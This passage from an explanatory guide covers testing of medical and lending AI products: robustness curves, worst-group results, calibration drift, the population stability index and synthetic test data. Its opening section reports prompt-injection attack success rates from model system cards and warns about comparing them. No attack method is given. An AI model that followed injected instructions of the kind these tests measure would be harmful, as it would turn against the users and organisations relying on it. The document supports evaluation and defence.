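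Scores from different cards are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. The news site The Decoder reported from an earlier card that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the Gray Swan benchmark. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. Between the two cards, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report and began to include answers from the older backup model, so a supplier that quoted the lower figure today would be citing an easier test.

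Results for web browsing look much better. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of browsing tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Anthropic's September card adds that testers developed its browser attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, then applied them to newer ones, so the newer models' low scores partly reflect the use of older attacks.

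In OpenAI's results, by contrast, a higher score means better resistance. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is the card for two models that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in October. Its scores for indirect injection were 97.13% for Sol and 95.80% for Luna, according to 鲍's article *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. If these are shares of attacks resisted, the attack success rates are 2.87% and 4.20%. The article does not give the number of attempts, so the figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's results for 15 or 200 attempts.

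TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the previous generation's indirect attack success rates as 3.77% for Sol and 2.94% for Luna. Sol therefore seems to have improved and Luna to have got worse, unless OpenAI changed the test. Direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. A supplier that quoted the direct figure for a product that reads letters would make the model look about 75 times as resistant as it was in the indirect test, which is the relevant one. TechRepublic stresses that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. 鲍 reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red both to strengthen the GPT-6 models and to test them, so their scores may overstate their resistance, as can happen with adversarial training generally.

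Anthropic runs its probes in many of its own products, but a company that rents the model may not get them. The X-ray supplier should check whether its access includes the probes before it quotes a result "with safeguards". A system card can help the supplier choose a model, but the supplier still has to test its own letter filter in the finished product.

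## Robustness, stability and the limits of tested performance

A product can also fail without being attacked, for example when scanners age, staff change how they work, or suppliers release new versions. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change, and stability is how consistent outputs and performance stay across repeated runs, retraining and time. Each term covers several properties that need separate tests.

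| Property | What the supplier measures | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to accidental change | Performance as ordinary conditions get worse | Sensitivity on noisy or slightly rotated X-rays |
| Robustness to attack | Performance when someone chooses the most damaging change | Sensitivity on X-rays that an attacker has altered |
| Repeatability | Agreement between repeated measurements under the same conditions | Scores for one test object, imaged ten times on one scanner |
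| Reproducibility | Agreement under different conditions that the supplier chose in advance | Scores for the same object on five scanners with five operators |
| Stability under retraining | Agreement between models that the supplier trained in the same way | The share of patients whose priority changes after retraining |
| Stability over time | Performance of an unchanged product in successive months | Sensitivity in January and in July |

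A classifier that scores the same collapsed lung 0.2 every time is repeatable but wrong. A classifier can withstand random noise but fail against a much fainter change chosen by an attacker. It can also withstand altered images but fail on a new brand of scanner, because the scanner changes the whole image in ways the attack tests didn't include. Two versions of a classifier might each catch 90% of urgent cases but miss different patients.

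In its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks suppliers to assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", to an extent that depends on the risk. It notes that shifted or rotated images, changes in light intensity and random noise can affect image classifiers, but leaves the supplier to decide how severe the tests should be. It also asks for evidence of repeatability and reproducibility where feasible and appropriate.

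The FDA uses "stability study" in a narrower sense. It suggests one for devices that track a patient's measurements over time and need periodic recalibration, which might include a wearable blood-pressure monitor. The X-ray supplier could correctly mark the stability study "not applicable" in its submission, but the hospital would still need evidence that the classifier will work as well next year as it does now.

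### From a performance curve to a stated limit

Suppliers often describe robustness with one figure, such as "93% sensitivity on noisy images". A hospital can't use this figure without knowing how noisy the images were. A curve is more useful because it shows performance at each level of severity.

Suppose the X-ray supplier decides before testing that sensitivity must be at least 85%. It takes one urgent X-ray from each of 500 patients and adds increasing amounts of random noise, the speckle that appears when a scanner uses a low dose of radiation. The noise level in the table is the standard deviation of the changes in brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255.

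| Noise level | Urgent X-rays caught, out of 500 | Sensitivity | Lower 95% confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 470 | 94% | 91.6% |
| 5 | 465 | 93% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 455 | 91% | 88.2% |
| 15 | 435 | 87% | 83.8% |
| 20 | 400 | 80% | 76.3% |

At noise level 15, the measured sensitivity is still above 85%, but the lower confidence bound is below it. The supplier should therefore write, "Our evidence supports a sensitivity of at least 85% up to noise level 10. At level 15, the lower confidence bound was below 85%." The FDA describes the same kind of comparison, between a confidence bound and a goal set in advance, and generally doesn't accept a main conclusion that rests on the measured percentage alone.

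The limit depends on the amount of test data as well as on the classifier. If the supplier had tested 2,000 X-rays and again caught 87% at level 15, the lower bound would have been about 85.5%, and the supplier could have claimed the higher limit. A supplier with a small test set should therefore report a stricter limit, which gives it a reason to collect more data.

The supplier must set the minimum before it sees the curve, or it could choose 80% afterwards and claim a limit of 15. It should also report false alarms at each noise level, because noise might raise the scores of routine images. A hospital can use the limit only if it can measure noise on its own scanners. The supplier could explain how to do this with an image of a plain test block.

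A limit for noise applies only to images with no other defects. An X-ray at noise level 10 may also be blurred because the patient moved, and the classifier might fail on that combination even if it passed separate tests for noise and blur. The supplier should test the combinations that hospitals commonly see and state which ones it did not test.

### Worst-group performance

An average can hide a group of patients or a type of machine for which the product works badly. Worst-group performance is the lowest result among groups that the supplier defined in advance. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial AI product on 22,673 mammograms (breast X-rays) from six Swiss screening sites, which used machines from three manufacturers. The product gives each mammogram a score of up to 100. The researchers first applied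 a threshold of 23 to all three makes of machine, and then chose a separate threshold for each.

| Machine | Cancers | Caught with the shared threshold | Caught with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 67 (90.5%) | 65 (87.8%) |
| Philips | 35 | 23 (65.7%) | 27 (77.1%) |
| GE | 21 | 19 (90.5%) | 19 (90.5%) |
| All | 130 | 109 (83.8%) | 111 (85.4%) |

A supplier that reported only the 83.8% would have hidden the problem with the Philips machine. Separate thresholds helped and also cut the share of mammograms the product flagged from 18.6% to 12.7%, but the researchers still judged its performance on the Philips machine poor.

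The 65.7% is based on only 35 cancers, so its confidence interval is wide, from about 48% to 81%. The scores of all the mammograms are stronger evidence that the machine made a difference. After the researchers adjusted for age, breast density and other differences between the women, average scores were still about 10 points lower on the Philips machine than on the other two. An executive at the product's maker told the researchers that the product was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. This may explain the lower scores, but the study did not test it.

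Blum and colleagues simulated the product making decisions alone on past images, although its maker intends it to assist radiologists. They also chose the thresholds and measured performance on the same mammograms, so separate thresholds would probably help less with new patients.

Google's mammography system also needed its threshold recalibrated when it moved from past mammograms to live cases, because the data differed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test on 115,973 past mammograms from five services in Britain's National Health Service, followed by a trial at 12 sites in which the system ran on 9,266 new cases without affecting care. Equipment settings may be one cause of such differences. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* covers 498 British mammography systems and reports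 a range of image-processing versions, settings and doses, but it did not measure their effect on any AI product.

The FDA suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate for a clinical test. Those sites could all use the same brand of scanner, so a hospital should check whether the supplier tested the system with the hospital's own scanner model.

A low result for one group can also be due to chance. Suppose the X-ray classifier truly catches 90% of urgent cases in each of ten groups, and the supplier tests 20 urgent patients per group. The lowest measured sensitivity would typically be about 80%. The supplier should report the number of patients in each group and test a surprisingly weak group again on new patients before drawing a conclusion.

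### Repeated measurements

A frozen classifier normally gives the same score each time it receives the same file, so running one file 100 times tests very little. The supplier needs to repeat the imaging as well. The FDA accepts that some devices cannot be tested this way on patients because repeated use would harm them, and gives radiation as an example. The X-ray supplier could instead use a phantom, an object that imitates a human chest.

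The FDA names two statistics for these studies, the standard deviation of the scores and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. If repeated images of one phantom give an average score of 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the coefficient of variation is only about 5.6%. But with the threshold at 0.7, about 31% of the repeats would put the same "patient" in the routine queue, assuming the scores follow a normal distribution. The same standard deviation around an average of 0.95 would almost never change the decision. A supplier should therefore also report how often the decision changes, especially for scores near the threshold.

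Language models can give different answers to the same input. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI*, a law firm's summary of the August discussion paper, notes that the agency thinks this may create risks that traditional software does not have. For the letter summaries, an average omission rate of 5% could mean that the model omits something from the same 5% of letters every time, or from every letter 5% of the time. The supplier can tell these cases apart by running each letter ten times. About 5% of letters would have at least one summary with an omission in the first case, and about 40% in the second.

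### Retrained and updated models

Because training starts from random parameters, a supplier that trains a model twice on the same data can get two different models. Suppose the X-ray supplier trains five versions with different random starts, and their sensitivities on one test set are 91%, 90%, 88%, 91% and 85%. The average is 89% and the standard deviation is about 2.5 percentage points. If the supplier sells one of the 91% versions, next year's retrained model could be noticeably worse even if nothing has gone wrong.

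Average performance can also improve while some patients get worse results. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an older and a newer version of a commercial product on 117,709 past mammography examinations from Norway. The product scores each examination from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning a high risk of cancer. Among 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. The newer version raised 58 of these cancers to a score of 10 but lowered 11 others from 10. For three of the 11, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion, so at least some of these cancers were not hard for people to see.

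The researchers also examined 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening examination that found no cancer. The older version gave 90 of them the top score of 10 and the newer version gave 89, but 23 cancers had gained the top score and 24 had lost it. The newer version had a different design and more training data, so the changes cannot be attributed to retraining alone. They still show why a hospital should ask how many cases an update gained and lost.

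The FDA asks suppliers to describe any differences between the tested and released versions, and to assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness. For a retrained classifier, the supplier could meet this request by running both versions on the same images and having a radiologist review every urgent case that only the old version caught.

### Calibration and change over time

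A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of needing intensive care, about 20 of them should need it. Calibration is different from ranking, which means putting patients in order of risk. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than a random patient who does not.

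*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a thyroid cancer model that ranked patients outside its development group well, with an AUROC of nearly 0.90. But only about 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Overestimating risk this way would do little harm if doctors used the model only to decide whom to see first, but it could lead to unnecessary treatment if they treated everyone above a fixed risk.

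Calibration can also worsen while a model is in use. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The performance of one system, which predicted whether an inpatient would need intensive care within 24 hours, changed as follows.

| Period | AUROC | Calibration slope |
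|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | 0.82 | 1.01 |
| First six months of use | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| After six months | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The ideal calibration slope is 1, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 83%, and a predicted 10% to about 17%. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have seen almost no change in the first six months. The pattern was different in a system that used medical images, where the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79 while the slope fell only to 0.89.

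Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. For example, laboratory results were more often still pending when a model made its prediction. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas the true outcomes took weeks to arrive for some of the systems. However, Kopanitsa studied one organisation, and the associations do not prove that missing data caused the decline. The systems may also have changed the outcomes. If a warning leads staff to treat a patient early and the patient avoids intensive care, a correct prediction will look like an overestimate.

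*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model for predicting death after surgery had only a modest fall in AUROC when researchers tested it on new patients, even though these patients differed from those in the original data.

Results for lending models are also mixed. *PDx* (2025) reports that every type of credit model in its experiments lost performance over time without updates. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) describes a model trained on the American company LendingClub's 2013 loans and tested on its 2016 loans. The model still ranked borrowers about as well, but its predicted default rates no longer matched the actual ones. Recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to fit recent outcomes, largely corrected this. A bank that only ranked applicants might not have noticed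 the problem, but one that used the probabilities to set interest rates would have mispriced its loans.

### The population stability index

Banks often can't wait for outcomes, because it may take a year to find out who defaults. Many therefore monitor the applicants themselves with the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bins, such as bands of credit score, and calculates

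PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*),

where *e* is the share of applicants in a bin when the supplier developed the model, *a* is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here is an invented example.

| Risk band | Share at development (*e*) | Share now (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.054 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 (after rounding) |

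According to a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses this rule. By this rule, the bank in the example has seen a small change.

The PSI formula does not use data on defaults, so it cannot show whether the model's predictions are right. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 2%, 5% and 12% for the three bands, and borrowers in each band still default at those rates. The overall default rate rises from 4.9% to 6.4% because more high-risk people now apply, but the model is as accurate as before. In a recession, the mix of applicants might stay the same, giving a PSI of zero, while the default rate doubles in every band and the model becomes badly wrong.

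The population stability index (PSI) may be high even when the same kinds of people are applying. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a model that treats frequent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit record for a marketing campaign, every applicant appears riskier although nobody's circumstances have changed. The bank has to investigate the cause before deciding whether to replace the model.

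The rule of thumb is also not adjusted for the number of applicants and bins. With ten equal bins and only 100 applicants, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.09 on average. An empty bin makes the index infinite, and a small bin can dominate it, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. For example, a bin that grows from 0.5% to 8% of applicants adds about 0.21 to the index.

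That paper proposes replacing the fixed cut-offs with a statistical test. The test accounts for sample size, but it may alert banks with many customers to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that with 100,000 applicants, a standard test detects a change in the share of men from 50% to 50.5%. A supplier should therefore report the PSI with the number of applicants, the bins and the share in each, then add calibration results once the outcomes are known.

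### Declining to answer

A supplier can build some limits into the product, so that it withholds a result or flags the input when an input falls outside the tested range. The X-ray system might return "no score" for an image above noise level 10. This differs from the "undecided" result in the EU's draft rules for drug manufacturers, which depends on the model's confidence. Confidence is unreliable for unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier trained only on chest X-rays might give an X-ray of a foot a score of 0.99. IMDRF lists inputs unlike the training data among the risks that device makers should consider.

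To test this function, the supplier needs inputs from both sides of the limit. It should report the detection rate for out-of-range images and the false-alarm rate for acceptable ones. The out-of-range set should include near misses, such as images of children's chests or images at noise level 12, because unrelated images, such as a photograph of a cat, are too easy to reject.

A quality check that rejects images can also make a product look more accurate than it is. The FDA warns that the rejected images may simply be difficult ones. It recommends reporting how many cases the check rejects, then recalculating performance as if the model had got all of them wrong.

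| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 60 | 10 |
| Scored | 940 | 990 |
| Caught | 893 | 921 |
| Sensitivity on scored images | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Worst-case sensitivity | 89.3% | 92.1% |

Product A looks better if the supplier leaves out the rejected images, but product B catches more urgent cases. Researchers face the same problem when a product cannot process some images. Blum and colleagues left out 485 mammograms for this reason, and another 4,256 from a site whose machine was incompatible with the product for most of the study. They reported both numbers, so readers can judge how much the exclusions might matter.

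The supplier should also break down rejections by patient group and equipment. If the X-ray product rejects 2% of images overall but 15% of those from portable scanners, it will often give no score for patients who are too ill to leave their beds. The hospital's settings determine where images without a score go in the reading queue. If they go to the top, radiologists have more to read but urgent patients do not wait. If they join the routine queue, every rejected urgent case is missed, and the worst-case figure is the actual one. A test of the rejection function should therefore follow rejected images into the reading queue.

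## Synthetic data as evidence of robustness and stability

The X-ray supplier was already using artificial data when it added noise to 500 real X-rays to plot the curve from which it took its limit. Suppliers can also test on cases that never came from a patient. In its draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA defines synthetic data as data created artificially, for example by statistical modelling or computer simulation. Such data generally imitate patient data without containing real information about any individual. An X-ray with added noise doesn't meet the last part of that definition, because it still shows a real patient's chest. The term covers very different kinds of data, so a supplier should always say how it made the cases.

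### Three ways to make a synthetic case

| Kind | How the X-ray supplier makes it | Where the label comes from | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered real case | Adds noise to a real X-ray, rotates it or blurs it | The real patient's diagnosis | Robustness to that change, including changes an attacker chooses |
| Simulation from physics or rules | Builds a digital chest and calculates how X-rays pass through it | The supplier put the disease there | How performance varies with disease size, radiation dose or body size, and how much scores vary when the imaging is repeated |
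| Output of a generative model | Trains a model on real X-rays and asks it for new ones | The diagnosis the supplier asked for | Possible weak spots in small groups or a changed mix of patients, which real cases then have to confirm |

Altered real cases are the easiest kind of synthetic data to make, and the easiest to check, since the original is available for comparison. Their value as evidence depends on how realistic the alteration is. In a scanner, noise enters at the detector, and the scanner's software then sharpens and smooths the image, which changes the texture of the noise. Noise that a supplier adds to the finished image lacks this texture. The X-ray classifier could therefore pass at noise level 10 and still fail on a real low-dose image with the same measured noise. Testing it on a few dozen real low-dose images would show whether this happens.

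Simulation also works for text. A simple program can write 1,000 referral letters that mention "sudden breathlessness" in the first, middle or last paragraph, so the supplier knows that every summary must include that symptom. The letters will be tidier than those a family doctor writes in a hurry.

Generative models can produce more natural-looking images than simulation can, and usually do so faster. But they learn only from finished images. Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2023) point out in *Knowledge-based in silico models and dataset for the comparative evaluation of mammography AI* that such models typically learn the scanner's noise and artefacts along with the anatomy. They also cannot learn details of the body that the scanner never recorded.

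### Finding failures and estimating performance

A supplier can use any of these cases to look for failures or to estimate how well the product will perform in a hospital, but an estimate needs much stronger evidence.

To find a failure, the supplier needs only a believable case that the product gets wrong. It can then look for real cases of the same kind and check whether the product gets those wrong too. It doesn't matter how common such cases are in the synthetic set.

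When a supplier uses synthetic data to estimate performance, the mix of cases matters even if every image is perfectly realistic. Suppose the classifier catches 95% of large lung collapses and 70% of small ones. On a synthetic set with equal numbers of each, it catches 82.5%. At a hospital where 80% of collapses are large, it would catch 90%. A reported "82.5% sensitivity on synthetic data" therefore depends largely on the mix of cases the supplier chose.

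A pass is also weaker evidence than a failure. A failure on simulated small collapses gives the supplier something to investigate, but the product may pass only because the simulated collapses were too easy to see.

### Rare cases and single factors

Synthetic tests should reveal failures that real tests miss. Real test sets contain few rare and dangerous cases, but a supplier can generate as many as it likes. The supplier can also change one factor at a time and know the right answer for each case.

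Real cases are in short supply. If one chest X-ray in 5,000 shows a particular dangerous condition, a supplier needs about 500,000 X-rays to find 100 examples. Other tests would be unethical to run on patients, such as X-raying the same person five times just to compare doses.

But rare conditions are also hard to synthesize, because a generative model has been trained on few examples of them and a simulation needs someone who knows what they look like. Synthetic data help most with rare combinations of common features. Portable scanners, badly positioned patients and small collapses are all common, and the supplier can combine them even if its real test set contains only two patients with all three.

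Sizikova and colleagues at the FDA tested how well single-factor comparisons work in practice. They built 1,200 digital breasts, 300 at each of four levels of density (the proportion of glandular tissue, which can hide a tumour on a mammogram). They placed masses of varying size and density in half of them and simulated mammograms at five radiation doses, from 20% to 100% of the recommended level. The dataset, M-SYNTH, contains about 45,000 images and took about two weeks to produce on a computer cluster.

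The researchers trained one detection model on 410 real mammograms and tested it on M-SYNTH, using 50 images for each combination of settings. It found larger and denser masses more easily, as did models trained on the simulated images. Those models also did worst on dense breasts in most cases, which matches clinical experience. This agreement is some evidence that the simulation captures what makes a mass hard to see.

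The model trained on real mammograms scored lower overall than those trained on simulated ones. The experiment cannot show whether this was because the model was weaker or because the simulated images differed from those it was trained on. Sizikova and colleagues therefore recommend their method for comparisons and warn that the results may not indicate absolute performance in real use.

M-SYNTH also shows how hard it is to change only one factor. It varied mass size and mass density separately, but its simulated dense breasts were also smaller than the fatty ones and were compressed to 3.5 cm instead of 6 cm. This is realistic, because these properties go together in real women, but any difference in results between dense and fatty breasts could be partly due to size.

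The evidence on dose is unclear. According to the abstract, performance drops as dose falls, but according to the results section, dose made very little difference. Test sets of 50 images are too small to settle this. If 25 images had a mass, 25 had none and the AUROC was 0.80, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.92. A supplier that simulates its own cases can make more of them, so it has little excuse for using such small test sets.

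### Unrealistic cases and wrong labels

Unrealistic cases can make the classifier look better or worse than it is. A simulated collapse with an unnaturally sharp edge is easy to spot, so it inflates the test result. A strange texture in the simulated ribs might confuse the classifier and lower the result. If the supplier then retrained the product to handle that texture, it would be fixing a problem that does not occur in real patients' images.

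Comparisons between unrealistic images are usually defended on the assumption that the flaws lower all the scores by a similar amount, so the classifier will still do worse on small collapses than on large ones. This is plausible if the ribs look equally strange in every image, but the strange texture might hide small collapses and leave large ones visible. The texture would then create the difference the supplier was looking for.

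The reliability of the "known answer" depends on how the supplier made the case. An altered X-ray keeps its diagnosis only if the disease is still visible, and cropping can remove a collapsed lung from the image. In a simulation, the supplier knows that the disease is present, but it may be too faint for any radiologist to see. With a generative model, the label may be wrong because the model can produce a healthy lung when the supplier requests a collapsed one.

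Even a few wrong labels matter. Suppose a classifier is truly 93% accurate, and 5% of the synthetic labels are wrong at random. The measured accuracy will be

0.93 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.05 = 0.887,

or about 89%. If the labels are instead wrong in the same places as the classifier, perhaps because both learned from the same mislabelled X-rays, the measured accuracy will be too high. Radiologists can check a random sample of the synthetic images without seeing the requested diagnosis, and the supplier can report how often they disagreed with it.

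### Gaps in the generator's training data

A generative model trained on data that includes portable X-rays from 20 patients can produce 2,000 new ones, but these are variations on what it learned from those 20 patients and the others in the data. A confidence interval that treats the 2,000 images as separate patients will be far too narrow.

Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) give the best-known reply in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* A generator can learn general relationships from the whole dataset and apply them to a small group. For example, it could learn from all patients what a collapsed lung looks like, then draw one on a portable X-ray. The synthetic estimate for a small group could therefore be more accurate than one based on the group's few real cases.

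They tested this on five medical and financial datasets. They trained a generator on the real test set, produced the same number of synthetic records for every group, and measured a model's accuracy on them. They compared this with its accuracy on a much larger set of real records they had held back. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as age and sex, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 11.9 percentage points with synthetic data and 20.3 with the small real test set alone.

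That is a clear improvement, but an estimate typically 12 points off is a poor basis for approving a medical product. The researchers also left out combinations with fewer than 100 people, so the result does not cover the smallest groups. They caution that the method may fail when only a few real cases exist.

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*, found much larger problems on one of their datasets. They trained eight kinds of model to predict which bank customers would open a savings deposit. The models' true error rates ranged from 9.4% to 11.7%, but their error rates on synthetic customers ranged from 18.4% to 24.3%. The decision tree had the lowest true error rate of the eight but the highest error rate on the synthetic data.

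On a census dataset, the synthetic error rates were all within 3 percentage points of the true ones. The researchers used the same type of generator, CTGAN, on both datasets, so a supplier cannot justify a generator by citing its success on another dataset. Estimates also varied with the type of generator. For one bank model with a true error rate of 10.5%, four types gave estimates from 12.3% to 19.2%.

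Hoang Thanh and colleagues also measured the effect of a worsening generator directly, by inventing a population with a known distribution and moving the generator's output away from it in steps. Their method selects synthetic cases to give a cautious lower estimate of the error rate. The estimate was 1.5 points too low with a perfect generator and 3.7 points too low with the worst one. A supplier rarely knows the true distribution, so it usually cannot measure how far its own generator departs from it this way.

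### Generators that share data with the model

A synthetic test can be circular. Suppose the X-ray classifier relies on the faint mark that one scanner left on most of the urgent training images. If the supplier trains a generator on the same images, the generator will learn to put the mark on urgent X-rays. The classifier will then do well on thousands of synthetic images because it still relies on the mark.

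The problem is worse if one generator supplies both the training and test data. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) explains that this biases the estimate, because the model has learned patterns specific to that generator. It suggests testing on data from separately trained generators, which reduces the bias. But if those generators were all trained on the same real records, they will share any gaps in those records.

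Van Breugel and colleagues avoided the worst form of circularity by training their generator on test data that the model had never seen. Hoang Thanh and colleagues had a different kind of overlap, because they trained their generator on the same large set of real records that they used to calculate the true error. A supplier with only 500 labelled cases could not do this, so its results would probably be worse than theirs.

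A physics simulation needs no training images, which removes one source of overlap. But testing with it is circular if the supplier also used the simulation to develop the product. Models trained on M-SYNTH scored higher on it, as one would expect, although the experiment doesn't prove that familiarity with the simulated data was the cause.

The FDA's draft says test data should generally come from clinical sites that supplied no training data. A supplier can apply the same rule to the generator by training it on X-rays from hospitals that contributed no data to the classifier. If the supplier bought the generator and doesn't know whose images it was trained on, the supplier should disclose that. For the letter summaries, a supplier should avoid using the same language model to write both the test letters and the summaries, since text in the model's own style may be unusually easy for it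 to summarise.

### Tests of stability

Simulation can replace some repeated measurements that would expose patients to radiation. The supplier can image one digital chest 100 times with different random noise and record how often the urgency score crosses 0.7. This will probably understate the real variation, because a simulation contains only the variation that its makers put in. This one varies only the noise, while real patients also breathe and move, and different operators position them differently.

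A supplier can check for unannounced changes to the rented language model by repeatedly testing its product on a fixed set of synthetic letters. The letters need little realism, because the supplier is only comparing the product's results with its earlier results. Hospitals could run these tests themselves, since rule-based letters contain no patient's details. The tests cannot reveal a change in the real letters, because the test letters stay the same.

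To study how a model would perform on a different patient population, the supplier has to change the synthetic data deliberately. Van Breugel and colleagues did this with models that predict death in men with prostate cancer. They trained the models and a generator on data from American patients, then took only the values of some characteristics from British patients and had the generator fill in the rest. The resulting estimates of accuracy on British patients were wrong by 2.3 percentage points on average, compared with 25.8 points for estimates from the American test set.

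The method assumes that the remaining characteristics relate to the known ones in the same way in both countries. The test was also easier in one respect than a real move between countries, because the researchers selected equal numbers of patients who died and who survived from each country's data, which removed any difference in death rates. A supplier that expects disease prevalence to change would need to test that separately.

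### Showing that synthetic cases fit their purpose

Suppliers can support the use of synthetic data with four kinds of evidence: similarity to real data, expert review, agreement between results on real and synthetic data, and a record of how they made the synthetic data.

In *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting*, Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) proposed a report card to accompany each synthetic medical dataset. In *Beyond Fidelity*, Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into free software called ScoreCard. Both teams work at the FDA, but ScoreCard is not an FDA requirement. The software compares features such as brightness and texture between real and synthetic images. The table shows results for five synthetic datasets. Similarity compares how the features are distributed, and overlap compares the range they cover. On both measures,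 1 is a perfect match.

| Synthetic data | Real data for comparison | Similarity | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue images from a roughly trained generator | 16 tissue images | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Tissue images from a fine-tuned generator | The same 16 images | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Mammograms from a generator trained on Vietnamese images | 3,775 American mammograms | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Mammograms from a generator trained on Swedish images | The same mammograms | 0.90 | 0.76 |
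| Simulated head scans with contrast dye | 1,800 real head scans | 0.03 | Low |

The two mammogram generators also used different methods, so the difference between them may have nothing to do with the countries. The simulated head scans probably did poorly because the researchers made them by varying the blood vessels in one detailed digital head, while the real scans came from at least five manufacturers' machines. The simulated scans would be a bad basis for estimating performance across hospitals. They might still be adequate for testing whether a product copes with an unusual arrangement of blood vessels, because that test doesn't need variation in the scanners.

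High likeness to real data can be undesirable. ScoreCard counts how often a synthetic feature falls outside the range in the real data, as a sign of an implausible image, but a supplier testing rare cases may need images outside that range. Kahaki and colleagues set no pass marks and are still studying whether the scores predict how well models perform, so a good score does not guarantee that a test on the synthetic data will give the right answer.

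Expert review can catch errors that such statistics miss, like a rib that ends in mid-air. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) tried it with Philips in a trial programme called the AI Airlock. According to MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025), they used a language model to write artificial radiology reports, then compared these with real ones using both software and human experts. The artificial reports were realistic, but using AI to judge their quality had some limitations.

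Even if radiologists cannot tell synthetic X-rays from real ones, the classifier may treat them differently because it may respond to patterns that radiologists do not see. The supplier can also train a separate program to tell the two apart. If that program is right 99% of the time, the synthetic images differ consistently from the real ones, and the classifier might respond to that difference.

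The most direct evidence that simulated results can be trusted is that they agree with real ones. Suppose that the classifier catches 94% of urgent cases on real full-dose X-rays and 95% on simulated ones, and that at half dose it catches 90% on real X-rays and 91% on simulated ones. The supplier then has some reason, though not proof, to believe a simulated result of 80% at quarter dose, where it has no real images. If the real figure at half dose were 82%, the supplier would have no such reason.

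Kahaki and colleagues suggest that the record should cover the source data, how the synthetic data were generated, the details needed to repeat the process, ethical questions, intended uses, limitations, and the features the data represent. Each case also needs its own details. In their tissue dataset, about 44% of the accompanying information was missing for the synthetic images and 12% for the real ones. If the missing information includes patients' ages, a supplier cannot report results by age group, even if the images look realistic.

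### Correcting a large synthetic test with a small real one

A supplier with a few hundred real cases can use them to correct a much larger synthetic test. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies one such method, prediction-powered inference, to robots. Testers run some trials twice, once in the real world and once in a simulated copy, and use the difference in results to correct the results of many trials run only in simulation.

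In the X-ray example, the classifier is right on 93% of 5,000 synthetic cases. The supplier also has 400 real cases and makes a synthetic counterpart of each one. The classifier is right on 88% of the real cases and 92% of their counterparts. The synthetic cases are therefore too easy by about 4 points, and the corrected estimate is

93% + (88% − 92%) = 89%.

The same sum can be written as 88% + (93% − 92%). The counterparts of the 400 real patients were slightly harder than the 5,000 synthetic cases, so the real sample was probably slightly harder than average too. The method therefore adds one point to the real result.

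The 5,000 cases may suggest great precision, but most of the uncertainty comes from the 400 pairs. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*s*²/400 + 0.93 × 0.07/5,000),

where *s*² is the variance of the difference between the real and synthetic results in each pair. It depends on how often the classifier is right on one member of a pair and wrong on the other.

| Method | Pairs with different results, out of 400 | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
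|---|---|---|---|
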